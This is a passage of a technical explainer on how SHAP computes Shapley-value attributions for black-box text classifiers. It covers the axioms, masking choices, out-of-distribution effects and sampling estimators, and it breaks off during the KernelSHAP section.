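# How SHAP explains a black-box text classifier, and what it costs compared with gradient methods

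## The black-box setting and the Shapley value

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. For a text classifier, which sorts texts into classes such as "positive" and "negative", it gives each word or piece of a word a number for how much it raised or lowered the classifier's output on that text. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It is based on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. SHAP treats the pieces of text as the players and the classifier's output as the winnings.

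SHAP needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on models that nobody outside the company running them can inspect. However, it often needs hundreds or thousands of outputs to explain one text, while a gradient-based method needs one pass through the network or a few dozen.

### From a string to class scores

A typical text classifier is the default sentiment pipeline of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and publishes software for running them. Its tokenizer first splits the text into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and replaces each with an integer from a fixed vocabulary. In Hugging Face's *Behind the pipeline*, the sentence "I hate this so much!" becomes eight integers, six for its tokens and two for the markers at its start and end.

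The integers go into a version of DistilBERT fine-tuned on sentences from film reviews. DistilBERT is a transformer, a smaller version of the language model BERT. Its first layer turns each integer into a vector of 768 numbers, and the later layers update each vector using the vectors of the other tokens, so "bad" can have a different vector after "not" than it has alone. A small final layer, the classification head, converts the result into one raw score per class, called a logit. For "I hate this so much!" the logits are 4.1692 for negative and −3.3464 for positive. The softmax function rescales them into probabilities that sum to one, here 0.9995 and 0.0005.

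Computing the output from the input in this way is called a forward pass. In a backward pass, the software starts from one output and works back through the network, computing gradients, which measure how fast that output would change if each earlier number in the computation changed slightly. Training and gradient explanations both use backward passes, which require the model's weights.

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, point out that many commercial language systems give users access only to outputs. With such a system, called a black box, an explainer can submit any string, including strings that no person would write, and record the class scores, but it has no access to the weights, gradients or intermediate vectors. Somebody running DistilBERT on their own machine has access to all of these and may still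 prefer a black-box method. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives a practical reason, which is that people replace their models, and with a general method they don't have to learn a new kind of explanation each time.

Probabilities are an awkward scale for adding up contributions, because near 0 and 1 even a large change in the odds barely changes the probability. Going from 0.98 to 0.99, for example, roughly doubles the odds. Explanations of classifiers therefore often use the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at a probability of one half and has no upper or lower limit. With two classes and a softmax, the log-odds of "positive" is the positive logit minus the negative one, which is −7.52 for "I hate this so much!". A black-box user can't see the logits but can calculate the log-odds from the probability, up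 to rounding (the rounded probability 0.0005 gives −7.60).

An attribution is a score for each token that measures how much that token raised or lowered one output of the model on one text. The output has to be chosen first, because "positive" and "negative" need separate explanations, as does each class in a five-class model.

### Hiding tokens

When we can't look inside the model, we measure a token's effect by hiding it and seeing how the output changes. A masked text is a copy of the text with some tokens deleted or replaced with a neutral mask token. The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the tokens in the set S are visible. It equals the ordinary output when every token is visible and the base value when every token is hidden. Computing each v(S) takes one model call, which is one forward pass.

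In this example, the text is the three tokens "not bad film" and v is the log-odds of "positive". The numbers below are invented but plausible for a sentiment classifier.

| Visible tokens | v (log-odds) | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.50 |
| not | −1 | 0.27 |
| bad | −3 | 0.05 |
| film | 0 | 0.50 |
| not, bad | 2 | 0.88 |
| not, film | 0 | 0.50 |
| bad, film | −4 | 0.02 |
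| not, bad, film | 3 | 0.95 |

A token's measured effect depends on which other tokens are present. One shortcut for scoring tokens is to hide them one at a time from the full text. Hiding "not" drops the log-odds from 3 to −4, so "not" gets 7. By the same method, "bad" gets 3 and "film" gets 1. These scores add up to 11, although the whole text moved the output by only 3. Showing each token alone instead gives −1 for "not", −3 for "bad" and 0 for "film". Both scores for "bad" are correct, but the first measures its effect when added to "not" and "film", and the second measures its effect on its own.

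Hiding one token at a time can also make important tokens look irrelevant. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate this with the logical expression "1 OR 1". The result is still certainly 1 if either value is masked, so neither value seems to matter. Redundant wording in a review ("dreadful, just awful") could produce the same failure. Showing the classifier only one token, with the rest hidden, misses how that token changes the meaning of others. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) uses a film review that reads "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." The word "not" has no sentiment by itself, so its score should be about zero.

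### Averaging over orderings

Shapley's rule avoids choosing the company. Start with every token hidden and reveal them one by one, crediting each token with the change in v at the moment it appears. That change is the token's marginal contribution. Along any single ordering the credits sum to v(all) − v(none), because the intermediate values cancel. The credits do depend on the ordering, so the rule averages over all of them. Three tokens have six orderings:

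| Ordering | not | bad | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad, film | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| not, film, bad | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| bad, not, film | +5 | −3 | +1 |
| bad, film, not | +7 | −3 | −1 |
| film, not, bad | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| film, bad, not | +7 | −4 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2.83** | **−0.17** | **0.33** |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they sum to 3. (An ordering here is only an order of revealing. The visible words stay in their places in the sentence.)

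For a text of M tokens, with π standing for an ordering and Pre(i, π) for the set of tokens revealed before token i, the ordering form of the Shapley value is

φ(i) = (1/M!) × Σ over all π of [v(Pre(i, π) ∪ {i}) − v(Pre(i, π))]

Many orderings repeat the same comparison. What token i adds depends on which tokens came before it and not on the order in which they came. Grouping the orderings by that set gives the subset form:

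φ(i) = Σ over all S without i of w(S) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], where w(S) = |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains the weight by counting orderings. The tokens in S can be ordered in |S|! ways before token i, and the remaining tokens can be ordered in (M − |S| − 1)! ways after it. Dividing the product by M! gives the probability that exactly the tokens in S come before i in a random ordering. For "bad", the four sets are the empty set (weight 1/3), "not" (1/6), "film" (1/6) and "not, film" (1/3), and the weighted contributions sum to −1 + 0.5 − 0.67 + 1 = −0.17, as before.

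### The four properties

People usually justify choosing the Shapley value over other possible averages by listing four properties that a fair division ought to have and proving that only the Shapley value has all of them.

- **Efficiency.** The scores sum to v(all) − v(none). Nothing is left over, and no token gets credit for a change that did not happen.
- **Symmetry.** If two tokens add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them, they get the same score.
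- **Dummy.** A token that never changes the output, whatever else is visible, scores zero. "Film" is not a dummy: alone it does nothing, but it adds 1 when it joins "not" and takes away 1 when it joins "bad".
- **Additivity.** If one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

Shapley himself used three axioms. As Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* sets them out, his efficiency axiom already covers the dummy property.

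Efficiency is the property that most obviously distinguishes the Shapley value from its alternatives. The Banzhaf value, which comes from the same branch of game theory, gives every subset equal weight. For the three words in "not bad film", the Banzhaf values are 2.75, −0.25 and 0.25. These are similar to the Shapley values, but they sum to 2.75, which is 0.25 log-odds less than efficiency requires.

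Additivity is useful in classification. *Shapley in Context* (2026), a paper on financial text, explains one class at a time and then uses linearity, which is additivity plus scaling, to explain what drives a prediction from one class towards another. The attribution for the difference between two class scores is the difference between their attributions. The same holds for the log-odds of a two-class model, which is a difference of logits. An attribution computed on probabilities cannot be converted into one on log-odds, or the reverse, because the logarithm is not linear. However, someone who has stored all the model's outputs can recompute the attribution on the other scale without any new model calls.

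A sketch of the uniqueness proof also explains the odd score of "bad". The proof starts with a simple game that has value c when every token in some group is visible, and zero otherwise. Tokens outside the group are dummies and get zero. Tokens inside are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency they split c equally. Once the base value v(none) is subtracted, any value function is a sum of such games in exactly one way, so additivity determines every score.

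For "not bad film" the simple games pay:

- −1 for "not" and −3 for "bad" ("film" alone pays nothing);
- +6 for "not" and "bad" together, because the pair reaches 2 where the separate effects would give −4;
- +1 for "not" with "film", and −1 for "bad" with "film";
- +1 for all three together.

### Why "bad" scores near zero

The Shapley value of "bad" is its own −3, plus half of its +6 interaction with "not", half of its −1 interaction with "film" and a third of the +1 interaction among all three words, which gives −3 + 3 − 0.5 + 0.33 = −0.17. To build their method, Štrumbelj and Kononenko first defined the interactions, then divided each one equally among its participants, since it would not exist if any of them were missing. They then proved that the result is the Shapley value.

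The score is near zero because positive and negative contributions cancel. "Bad" contributes −3, −3 and −4 in the three orderings where it appears before "not", and +3 in each of the three where it appears after. Removing "bad" lowers the text's log-odds from 3 to 0, but a reader who sees only the final attribution can't distinguish it from a word the classifier ignores, like "the", and might wrongly conclude that it played no part.

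Real classifiers show the same kind of interaction as the invented example. In *SHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) estimated scores for groups of words in a film review classified by a fine-tuned DistilBERT, and the pair "not" and "bad" came out strongly positive. They also note that the Shapley value, which gives one number per token, contains no information about interactions by itself. One of the measures they estimate, the Shapley interaction index, takes the joint effect of a pair beyond its separate effects and averages it over which other tokens are visible. In the invented example, that excess is 6 with "film" hidden and 7 with it visible, so the pair scores 6.5, more than twice the highest score of any single token.

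### What Lundberg and Lee added

Before Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already published the formula for explaining classifiers with Shapley values, its link to the axioms, and a way to estimate the values by sampling. Lundberg and Lee contributed a common framework for methods that had looked unrelated, a uniqueness theorem for that framework, and the name SHAP.

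The frame treats an explanation as a model in its own right, one simple enough to read. Let z(i) be 1 if token i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. An additive explanation model has the form

g(z) = φ(0) + φ(1) z(1) + … + φ(M) z(M)

where φ(0) is the base value and the other coefficients are the attributions. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods produce explanations of this form. One is LIME, which fits a small linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass scores backwards through a network's layers. The remaining three (Shapley regression values, Shapley sampling values and Quantitative Input Influence) already used Shapley's equations. The six differ in how they arrive at the coefficients.

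They then asked for three properties. Local accuracy means g matches the classifier's output on the full input. Missingness means a feature absent from the input gets no credit. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same in every context, its score must not fall. Building on a 1985 result by the economist H. Peyton Young, Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive explanation has all three properties, and its coefficients are the Shapley values. An additive method with any other coefficients must break local accuracy or consistency, and they showed that LIME does so with its usual hand-picked settings. With the right settings, the same kind of regression returns Shapley values, which is the idea behind their estimator KernelSHAP.

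Consistency is arguably easier to defend to a user than additivity. Local accuracy makes g match the classifier on the full text, and the base value makes it match on the empty text, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a match when only some of the words are visible, and there g can be far off. So the Shapley values, though a fair division of one prediction, are a poor guide to what the model would do with a different text. For "not bad film", g is 2.83 z(not) − 0.17 z(bad) + 0.33 z(film). With only "bad" visible, g gives −0.17 and the classifier gives −3. With "not" and "film" visible, g gives 3.17 and the classifier gives 0.

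As Sarpong and Commey stress, the uniqueness theorem leaves the choice of value function v open, and different choices give different scores for the same prediction. Two people can compute exact Shapley values for the same review and get different scores because they hid the words differently. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the model's expected output given the features in S, so the base value is the expected output when nothing is known about the input. For most models, that expectation has to be approximated.

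Lundberg and Lee tested whether people find the Shapley division sensible. In one task, participants read about a sickness score that was 5 when a patient had only fever or only cough, 2 when the patient had both, and 0 otherwise. They then divided a score of 2 between the two symptoms, for which the Shapley answer is 1 each. In another task, three men got 5, 4 and 0 quiz questions right and together earned $5, based on the highest score. The Shapley division is $3, $2 and nothing. The participants' most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. The groups were small (30 and 52 people), and the models were simple enough to explain in a short story. The results are decent evidence that the rule matches intuitions about credit, but little evidence on whether the scores are faithful to a transformer with millions of weights.

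### Why exact calculation fails

The subset form requires v(S) for every set S of visible tokens. Each token is either visible or hidden, so a text of M tokens has 2^M masked versions, including the untouched text and the empty one. Every token's score uses the same outputs, so the whole attribution takes 2^M model calls. Three tokens take eight calls, one for each row of the first table, and 20 tokens take 1,048,576.

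Exact Shapley values can be computed for very short texts. Fumagalli and colleagues did so for 50 film-review texts of 14 tokens each, using 16,384 masked versions per text, to check their estimates. In Yang and colleagues' tests, KernelSHAP with a BERT classifier took 20.39 seconds per example for 2,000 masked texts on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. At that rate, all the masked versions of a 20-token sentence would take about three hours, and those of a 30-token sentence about four months. A hundredfold speed-up would allow fewer than seven extra tokens in the same time, and film and restaurant reviews are often hundreds of tokens long.

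Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact computation at around 20 features, which give about a million subsets. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) reached the same limit in *Verified SHAP* when they tested the shap software library's exact routine, which enumerates every subset, on small networks for tabular data. The routine finished within seconds for up to about a million subsets, but beyond that it ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte graphics processor.

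A faster exact algorithm for black boxes is unlikely to appear soon, because computing Shapley values exactly for general neural networks is #P-hard. Theorists regard #P-hard counting problems as even harder than NP-hard ones. Particular networks can be easier than the worst case, and Boetius and colleagues take advantage of this with an algorithm that rules out whole families of subsets at once. It computed exact values on tabular data with 2^25 subsets, about 33 million. But it works through the network layer by layer to bound the output, which requires the weights, so it can't be used on a black box.

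## How the text is masked and sent to the classifier

The SHAP library is a Python package that implements Lundberg and Lee's method. For Hugging Face models, it automatically builds the masked texts, sends them to the classifier and converts the outputs into values of v(S). Several of its default settings affect the attributions.

### One query through the library

*Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, a notebook in SHAP's documentation, explains predictions of the DistilBERT sentiment pipeline. The user passes the pipeline to SHAP in one line of code. SHAP then adds a masker, which hides tokens, and a wrapper, which calls the model and rearranges its output.

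For "I like this movie." the masker has seven positions. Five are the tokens "I", "like", "this", "movie" and the full stop, and two are the start and end markers. To hide "like this", the library gives the masker a binary mask, which is a list of seven true-or-false values, here with "false" in the third and fourth places. The masker copies the original characters at every "true" and writes a mask token at every "false". The result is an ordinary string: the word "I", two mask tokens, and "movie." (The space before "movie" disappears, because the masker hides it together with "this". This makes no difference to DistilBERT, but some tokenizers give a word a different integer depending on whether a space comes before it.)

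The pipeline tokenizes the new string from scratch and runs one forward pass. It returns a list of labels with scores, which the wrapper turns into a row with one number per class. The log-odds of "positive" are 5.16 for the full sentence and 0.60 with "like this" hidden. These are two values of v(S), and the library computes the others it needs in the same way.

The masker keeps separator tokens such as the end marker visible even where the mask has "false", according to the source code quoted in *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, a Chinese-language blog post. So the base value is the output for a row of mask tokens with markers around it, rather than for an empty input.

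### What the classifier has to return

According to SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers*, the procedure works with any Python function that takes a list of strings and returns scores, so it doesn't depend on Hugging Face. For a commercial service, the function would send the strings over the internet and collect the probabilities. The library can't find the right tokenizer for such a function, so the user must also supply a masker.

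The function should return a score for every class, in the same order each time. A Hugging Face pipeline normally returns only the highest-scoring class, which could be "positive" for one masked text and "negative" for the next. The current instructions for SHAP therefore set the pipeline's top_k option to None so that it returns every score. Older examples use an option called return_all_scores, which SHAP's *Release notes* list as deprecated. The wrapper uses the labels to put each score in the right column. In *SHAP Implementation In BERT*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user got an error at this step because the output had no label.

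### Word pieces and whole words

BERT-style tokenizers split rare words and separate hyphens, and SHAP scores each piece. One review in the notebook ends with "sci-fi", whose three tokens get 0.059, 0.014 and 0.039 on the probability scale, for a total of 0.112. This total generally differs from the Shapley value "sci-fi" would get as a single player, because the separate scores also depend on masked texts in which only part of the word is visible.

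Hiding pieces can also change the meaning of what remains. *TabSHAP* (2026) explains language models that classify table rows written out as text. It gives the example of hiding the "5" in "Age: 50", which leaves "Age: 0". The model's output may then change because the age is impossible, which has little to do with how much age matters. TabSHAP hides the whole field instead.

For ordinary prose, the usual equivalent is to mask whole words, which also reduces the number of players. SHAP's custom-tokenizer example does this with a six-emotion classifier. For "i didnt feel humiliated", the log-odds of "sadness" rise from a base value of −1.84 to 5.63. SHAP attributes 6.54 of this change to "humiliated", 1.22 to "feel", −0.20 to "i" and −0.09 to "didnt". A score near zero can result from large effects that cancel, as with "bad" in "not bad film". But here the classifier assigns sadness a probability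 close to 1 despite the negation, so it probably ignored "didnt".

### Probabilities or log-odds

By default, SHAP's wrapper passes on probabilities, but an option converts them to log-odds. The notebook recommends converting because probabilities are not additive and because log-odds make the scores sum correctly to the output. The second reason is mistaken, since efficiency guarantees the right sum on any scale. For the notebook's first review, the scores sum to the rise in probability from 0.437 to 0.924 or, after conversion, to the rise in log-odds from −0.25 to 2.50. A better reason to convert is that probabilities change little near 0 and 1.

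The scale can change which token matters most. The classifier gives the second review a 0.98 probability of being positive. On the probability scale, "Worth" has the highest score, 0.164, and an early "but" gets −0.114. On the log-odds scale, "but" has the largest score in magnitude, −1.74, and "Worth" gets 1.25.

The log-odds of a probability of 1 are infinite, and a service that rounds its outputs can return 1 for a slightly lower probability. For example, 0.99996 becomes 1.0000 at four decimal places. To avoid infinite log-odds, the user can cap probabilities at, say, 0.9999, which limits the log-odds to 9.2.

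With more than two classes, the log-odds of one class compare it with all the others together. If the classes have a natural order, a single combined score may be more useful. For FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial text, *Shapley in Context* subtracts the probability of "negative" from that of "positive" and ignores "neutral", which gives a score between −1 and 1.

### When a service returns only a label

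Some services return a label and no score. The simplest solution is to set v(S) to 1 if the masked text gets the same label as the full text, and to 0 otherwise. If the service returns "positive" only when the probability is above one half, two of the eight versions of "not bad film" are positive, "not bad" and the full text. The Shapley values are then 0.5 for "not", 0.5 for "bad" and 0 for "film", whereas "bad" had −0.17 on the log-odds scale. Both results are exact, but they differ because the label shows only whether the probability is above one half, while the log-odds also show how far masking moves the score.

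Using only labels loses a lot of information. Hiding "like this" lowers the log-odds for "I like this movie." from 5.16 to 0.60, but the label stays "positive", so v doesn't change. If the fully masked text also gets the original label, the scores sum to zero.

A large language model used as a classifier may also give different answers to the same prompt. The user can submit each masked text several times and use the share of answers that match the original label. *llmSHAP* (2025), which applies Shapley values to language models, warns that some of the axioms can fail when answers vary at random. For example, a token with no influence can get a non-zero score because the model's answer changed between calls. Storing and reusing the result for each set of visible tokens fixes the value of v(S), so the scores again add up to the correct total. However, the stored value still depends on the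 chance variation in the original answer. Averaging ten answers would reduce this noise but require ten times as many model calls.

### What goes in place of a hidden word

The notebook repeats its query with two settings changed. The masker now writes "..." instead of the mask token, and it uses one filler for a whole run of hidden tokens. The new string, "I ...movie.", gets log-odds of 4.22. So hiding "like this" lowers the log-odds by 4.56 with mask tokens and by 0.94 with dots. In every ordering where "like" and "this" come last, the two words share nearly five times as much credit under the first choice as under the second. The classifier, the sentence and Shapley's formula are the same both times, but the two value functions define different games. (The notebook changed the filler and the number of fillers together, so we can't tell which mattered more.)

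SHAP replaces hidden tokens with the tokenizer's mask token if it has one, and with "..." if it doesn't. Classifiers with different tokenizers can therefore get different replacements by default, which makes their attributions hard to compare.

The number of fillers can also affect the base value. With one mask token per hidden token, a fully masked review keeps its original length, and the notebook's two reviews have base values of 0.437 and 0.461. In the emotion example, texts of 4, 21 and 10 words all have the same base value, as expected if each one shrinks to a single "...". That base value corresponds to a probability of 0.14 for sadness, compared with 0.17 for an even split over six classes. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) describes a similar problem in a model that averages its token vectors before classifying. A completely masked input produced unequal class scores until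 the researchers applied the mask a second time.

The main options for a black-box user are these:

| Replacement | What the model must be able to handle | Cost of one v(S) | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask token | A token that stands for a missing word | 1 model call | Many models never learned such a token |
| Padding token | A filler in the middle of a sentence | 1 model call | Models normally see padding only at the ends, and skip it |
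| Deletion | Shortened and often ungrammatical text | 1 slightly cheaper model call | The remaining words can form a new statement |
| Plausible words | Ordinary text | 1 model call per sampled filling, plus the cost of generating it | The new words bring evidence of their own |

BERT and DistilBERT learned the mask token during pretraining, by predicting hidden words. GPT-type models learn to predict the next token and usually have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that this difference matters because a model trained to fill in masks has learned to treat the mask token as "no information at this position", while next-token models never learned to treat padding tokens or zero vectors that way.

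Padding tokens make the texts in a batch equally long. The model normally skips them because of an attention mask, a separate list passed in with the text. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) instead replaced words with padding tokens and let the model attend to them, which kept the text's length and the positions of the other words unchanged. It avoided using start and end markers as fillers because these can attract a lot of attention whatever the text is about. This wasn't entirely possible with the model Qwen, which uses the same token for padding and for the end of a text.

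Deletion works with any service that accepts strings. But deleting "not" from "not bad film" leaves "bad film", a normal phrase with the opposite meaning and no sign that anything is missing. Deletion also moves every later word to a new position. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids shifting the words and tokenizing the text again by changing the attention mask so that no other token can draw on the hidden one. This is a good option for someone running the model themselves, but a black-box user can't change the mask.

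People who do have access need to be careful about when they hide a word. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) compared deleting a word before BERT read the sentence with masking the word's vector afterwards. Over 728 comparisons, the two methods agreed moderately on the intensity of the sentiment and only weakly on the class probability. One reason is that once BERT has read the sentence, the other words' vectors already carry information about the masked word. Deletion also shifts word positions, so the comparison doesn't isolate this cause, but it does show that masking afterwards can't substitute for removing the word.

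### Filling in plausible words

Replacing hidden words with plausible ones gives the classifier normal-looking text. Of the four options, it also comes closest to the expected output in Lundberg and Lee's definition, but that requires averaging the classifier's output over many fillings, which is slow. With ten fillings per masked text, the 2,000 masked texts that took Yang and colleagues 20 seconds would take 200 seconds, plus the time to generate the words.

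Filling the gaps with a language model does not clearly give better results. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) examines the review "plot is fun but confusing", which a fine-tuned BERT classifies as negative. The model gives "plot is fun but brief" a 0.03 probability of being negative. Hiding "plot" and letting a language model fill the gap with "practice" raises that probability to 0.51. Revealing "plot" therefore seems to push strongly towards "positive", although Lu's reference ranking places it as the second most important word for "negative". Much of the measured effect comes from "practice", which isn't in the review.

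Lu compared such context-based fillings with words taken at random from other texts in the dataset. With BERT, the random words gave more faithful rankings on three of five datasets, even though they often make nonsense of the sentence. As a correction, Lu proposed giving more weight to fillings that leave the classifier unsure of the class, which improved the rankings in most tests. However, the weights apply only to the texts without the token, so the intermediate values no longer cancel and the scores lose the efficiency property.

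*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also treats a hidden token as unknown, which means it could be any token in the vocabulary. The method gets the probabilities from the language model under study, so it requires access to next-token probabilities, which many classification services don't report.

A person can also write the replacement text. *Shapley in Context* compares "The company reported strong earnings for this quarter" with the neutral "The company reported financial statement for this year". FinBERT scores them 0.94 and −0.04. Swapping phrases between the two gives "strong" a score of 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and "for this quarter" −0.02. This needs only one model call per set and avoids strange tokens. But someone has to write a matching neutral sentence for every text, and a different one would change the scores.

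### One formula, many Shapley values

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that the freedom to choose a value function makes the uniqueness theorem meaningless in practice. They compare three choices:

- **Conditional.** v(S) is the average output over inputs that share the visible features.
- **Baseline.** Hidden features take their values from one fixed reference input.
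- **Random baseline.** The reference input varies, and v(S) averages over a distribution of them.

The conditional version can give credit to features the model doesn't use. In one of their examples, the model outputs y² and doesn't use x. Nearly all the data has x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, but one rare case has x = 5 and y = 5. The output there is 25, compared with an average of about 2.5. In this data, if x is 5, y must be 5, so revealing either feature first raises the expected output to 25. Each feature therefore gets half of the difference of about 22.5. Under the baseline version, x gets zero. Similarly, a linear model of diabetes didn't use seven of its ten features, but all seven got non-zero conditional scores.

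Neighbouring words in text often predict each other, so if a classifier responded only to "Francisco", the conditional version would still give credit to "San". The conditional version is also hard to calculate for text. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every feature value in an input is unique in the data, all the features get equal scores. Long combinations of words rarely recur, so in practice the probabilities have to come from a language model, and a different language model would give different attributions.

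SHAP's text masker produces one masked string per set and does no averaging, so it calculates baseline Shapley values rather than the conditional ones in Lundberg and Lee's definition. Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose. *InstaSHAP* (2025) prefers the conditional version because the baseline version overemphasizes the model's algebra at the expense of the statistics of the data. The baseline version seems better for someone who wants to know which words a classifier depends on, since it assigns zero to words the classifier ignores, but it relies on the classifier's behaviour on strange inputs. *shapr* (2025), a software package for conditional Shapley values, criticizes methods that treat features as independent for evaluating the model on implausible combinations, where its output has little practical relevance.

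### The out-of-distribution objection

A classifier fine-tuned on complete sentences was not trained on inputs like "I [MASK] [MASK] movie", which researchers call out-of-distribution. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give a careful account of why this matters for text in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*.

An older version of the objection was that if a masked input lowers a model's performance, we can't tell whether the missing information or the unfamiliar format caused the drop. Hase and colleagues don't find this convincing for a single trained model, because replacing the words clearly caused the change in output. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data about words as evidence. On inputs unlike the training data, the output also depends on the random seed,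 the initial weights and the training settings, which nobody means to explain.

They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Hiding the only word leaves a single mask token, so every explanation compares the model's output for a word with its output for that token. The training data never included the mask token, so the model's output for it is largely an arbitrary result of how the model was initialized, but it still affects every word's score.

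To see how disruptive different replacements are, researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, with ten random seeds on each of two datasets. The datasets were SST-2, which contains film-review sentences, and SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers then hid 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. They hid the same tokens for every replacement method, so differences in accuracy came from the replacements.

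The mask token and the attention mask did best. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. On SST-2, vectors of zeros were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT, and deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa. Averaging over plausible words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. This is surprising, because that approach is meant to produce the most natural text, but it fits Lu's finding that the invented words add their own evidence.

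These results support SHAP's default for BERT-type models. Hase and colleagues found the mask token to be among the least disruptive options, but they still recommend changing how the model is trained. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) describes replacement with a mask token as free of out-of-distribution artefacts, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

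### Training on masked texts, and a cheaper correction

Their remedy is to show the model masked texts during training. For every training example, they add a copy with the same label in which only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens remain visible, chosen at random. For BERT on SNLI, this raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between replacement methods. Accuracy on normal texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. This loss may be avoidable, since *Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification* (2025) recommends randomly replacing tokens with the mask token during training to improve classifiers.

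The remedy is convincing for people who train their own classifiers, provided that they deploy the retrained model. If they keep using the original, the explanations will describe the wrong model. A black-box user can't retrain the classifier and can only ask the supplier whether it was trained on masked texts.

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) propose a way to correct predictions on masked inputs without changing the model. Masking often pushes predictions towards one class, which they call missingness bias. They measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and normal inputs. Their method, MCal, multiplies the logits by a small matrix and adds a constant for each class. The matrix and constants are fitted so that the corrected output on a masked input matches the model's original prediction as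 closely as possible. With two classes, this means fitting only six numbers. Because the bias grows with the amount of masking, they recommend a separate correction for each masking rate.

In tests on medical images, tables and text, MCal often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did. The text tests gave medical exam questions to the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and replaced hidden words with the made-up string "UNKWORDS". The evidence that MCal improves SHAP's explanations is weaker because the main test of this used brain scans, not text. Such a simple correction can remove a general bias towards one class, but it can't correct the model's error on a particular masked text.

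MCal needs logits, which many services don't provide. A service that returns all class probabilities gives almost the same information, because the log probabilities differ from the logits only by a constant shared by all classes. The user would also have to pay for model calls on a sample of normal and masked texts, but only once per classifier.

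## Estimating Shapley values by sampling masked texts

A 100-token review has about 10^30 masked versions, far too many to run through the classifier. Estimation software runs a few hundred or a few thousand of them and calculates approximate Shapley values from the classifier's outputs.

There are two general ways to estimate Shapley values by sampling. Ordering-based sampling follows the definition of the Shapley value and averages over random orderings. KernelSHAP fits a regression to the classifier's outputs for random masks.

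### Revealing tokens in random orders

Ordering-based sampling, also called permutation sampling, reveals the tokens one at a time and credits each change in the output to the token just revealed, as in the exact calculation. But it averages each token's credits over m randomly drawn orderings instead of all M!.

The estimates are correct on average because every ordering is equally likely. One ordering passes through M + 1 texts, from fully masked to complete. The first and last texts are the same for every ordering, so m orderings require m(M − 1) + 2 model calls, or roughly m × M. The recommended number in Captum, another explanation library, is 25 orderings, which means 2,477 calls for a 100-token review.

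Lundberg and Lee describe the older sampling method as estimating each feature's score separately, with two model calls for every marginal contribution. Revealing all the tokens one at a time in a sampled order nearly halves the number of calls, because each output serves both as the result of revealing one token and as the starting point for the next.

In "not bad film", the ordering "not, bad, film" gives the words scores of −1, 3 and 1, while their Shapley values are 2.83, −0.17 and 0.33. The scores from any ordering sum to 3, as the Shapley values do, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

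Following each ordering with its reverse improves the estimates. The reverse ordering, "film, bad, not", gives 7 for "not", −4 for "bad" and 0 for "film". Averaging the two orderings gives 3, −0.5 and 0.5, which is much closer to the Shapley values. The standard deviation of the estimate for "not" is 0.24 with an ordering and its reverse, compared with about 2.5 with two independent orderings, which take the same amount of computation.

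Pairing an ordering with its reverse helps because the average splits the joint effect of two tokens equally between them, as the Shapley value does. Each ordering credits the whole effect to whichever token appears second, and reversing the order changes which token that is. The remaining error comes from effects that need three or more tokens. In the example, the +1 that appears only when all three words are visible should be split equally among them, but the average gives half to "not", half to "film" and nothing to "bad". Pairing would help less with a text whose words interact mainly in larger groups.

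### KernelSHAP: a regression on random masks

KernelSHAP looks for the additive explanation model that best matches the classifier over all the masked texts, where "best" means having the smallest weighted sum of squared errors. With the right weights, its coefficients are the Shapley values. (Lundberg and Lee discovered while preparing their paper that econometricians had already published an equivalent result.) The weight of a text with s of its M tokens visible is

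π(s) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s tokens out of M.

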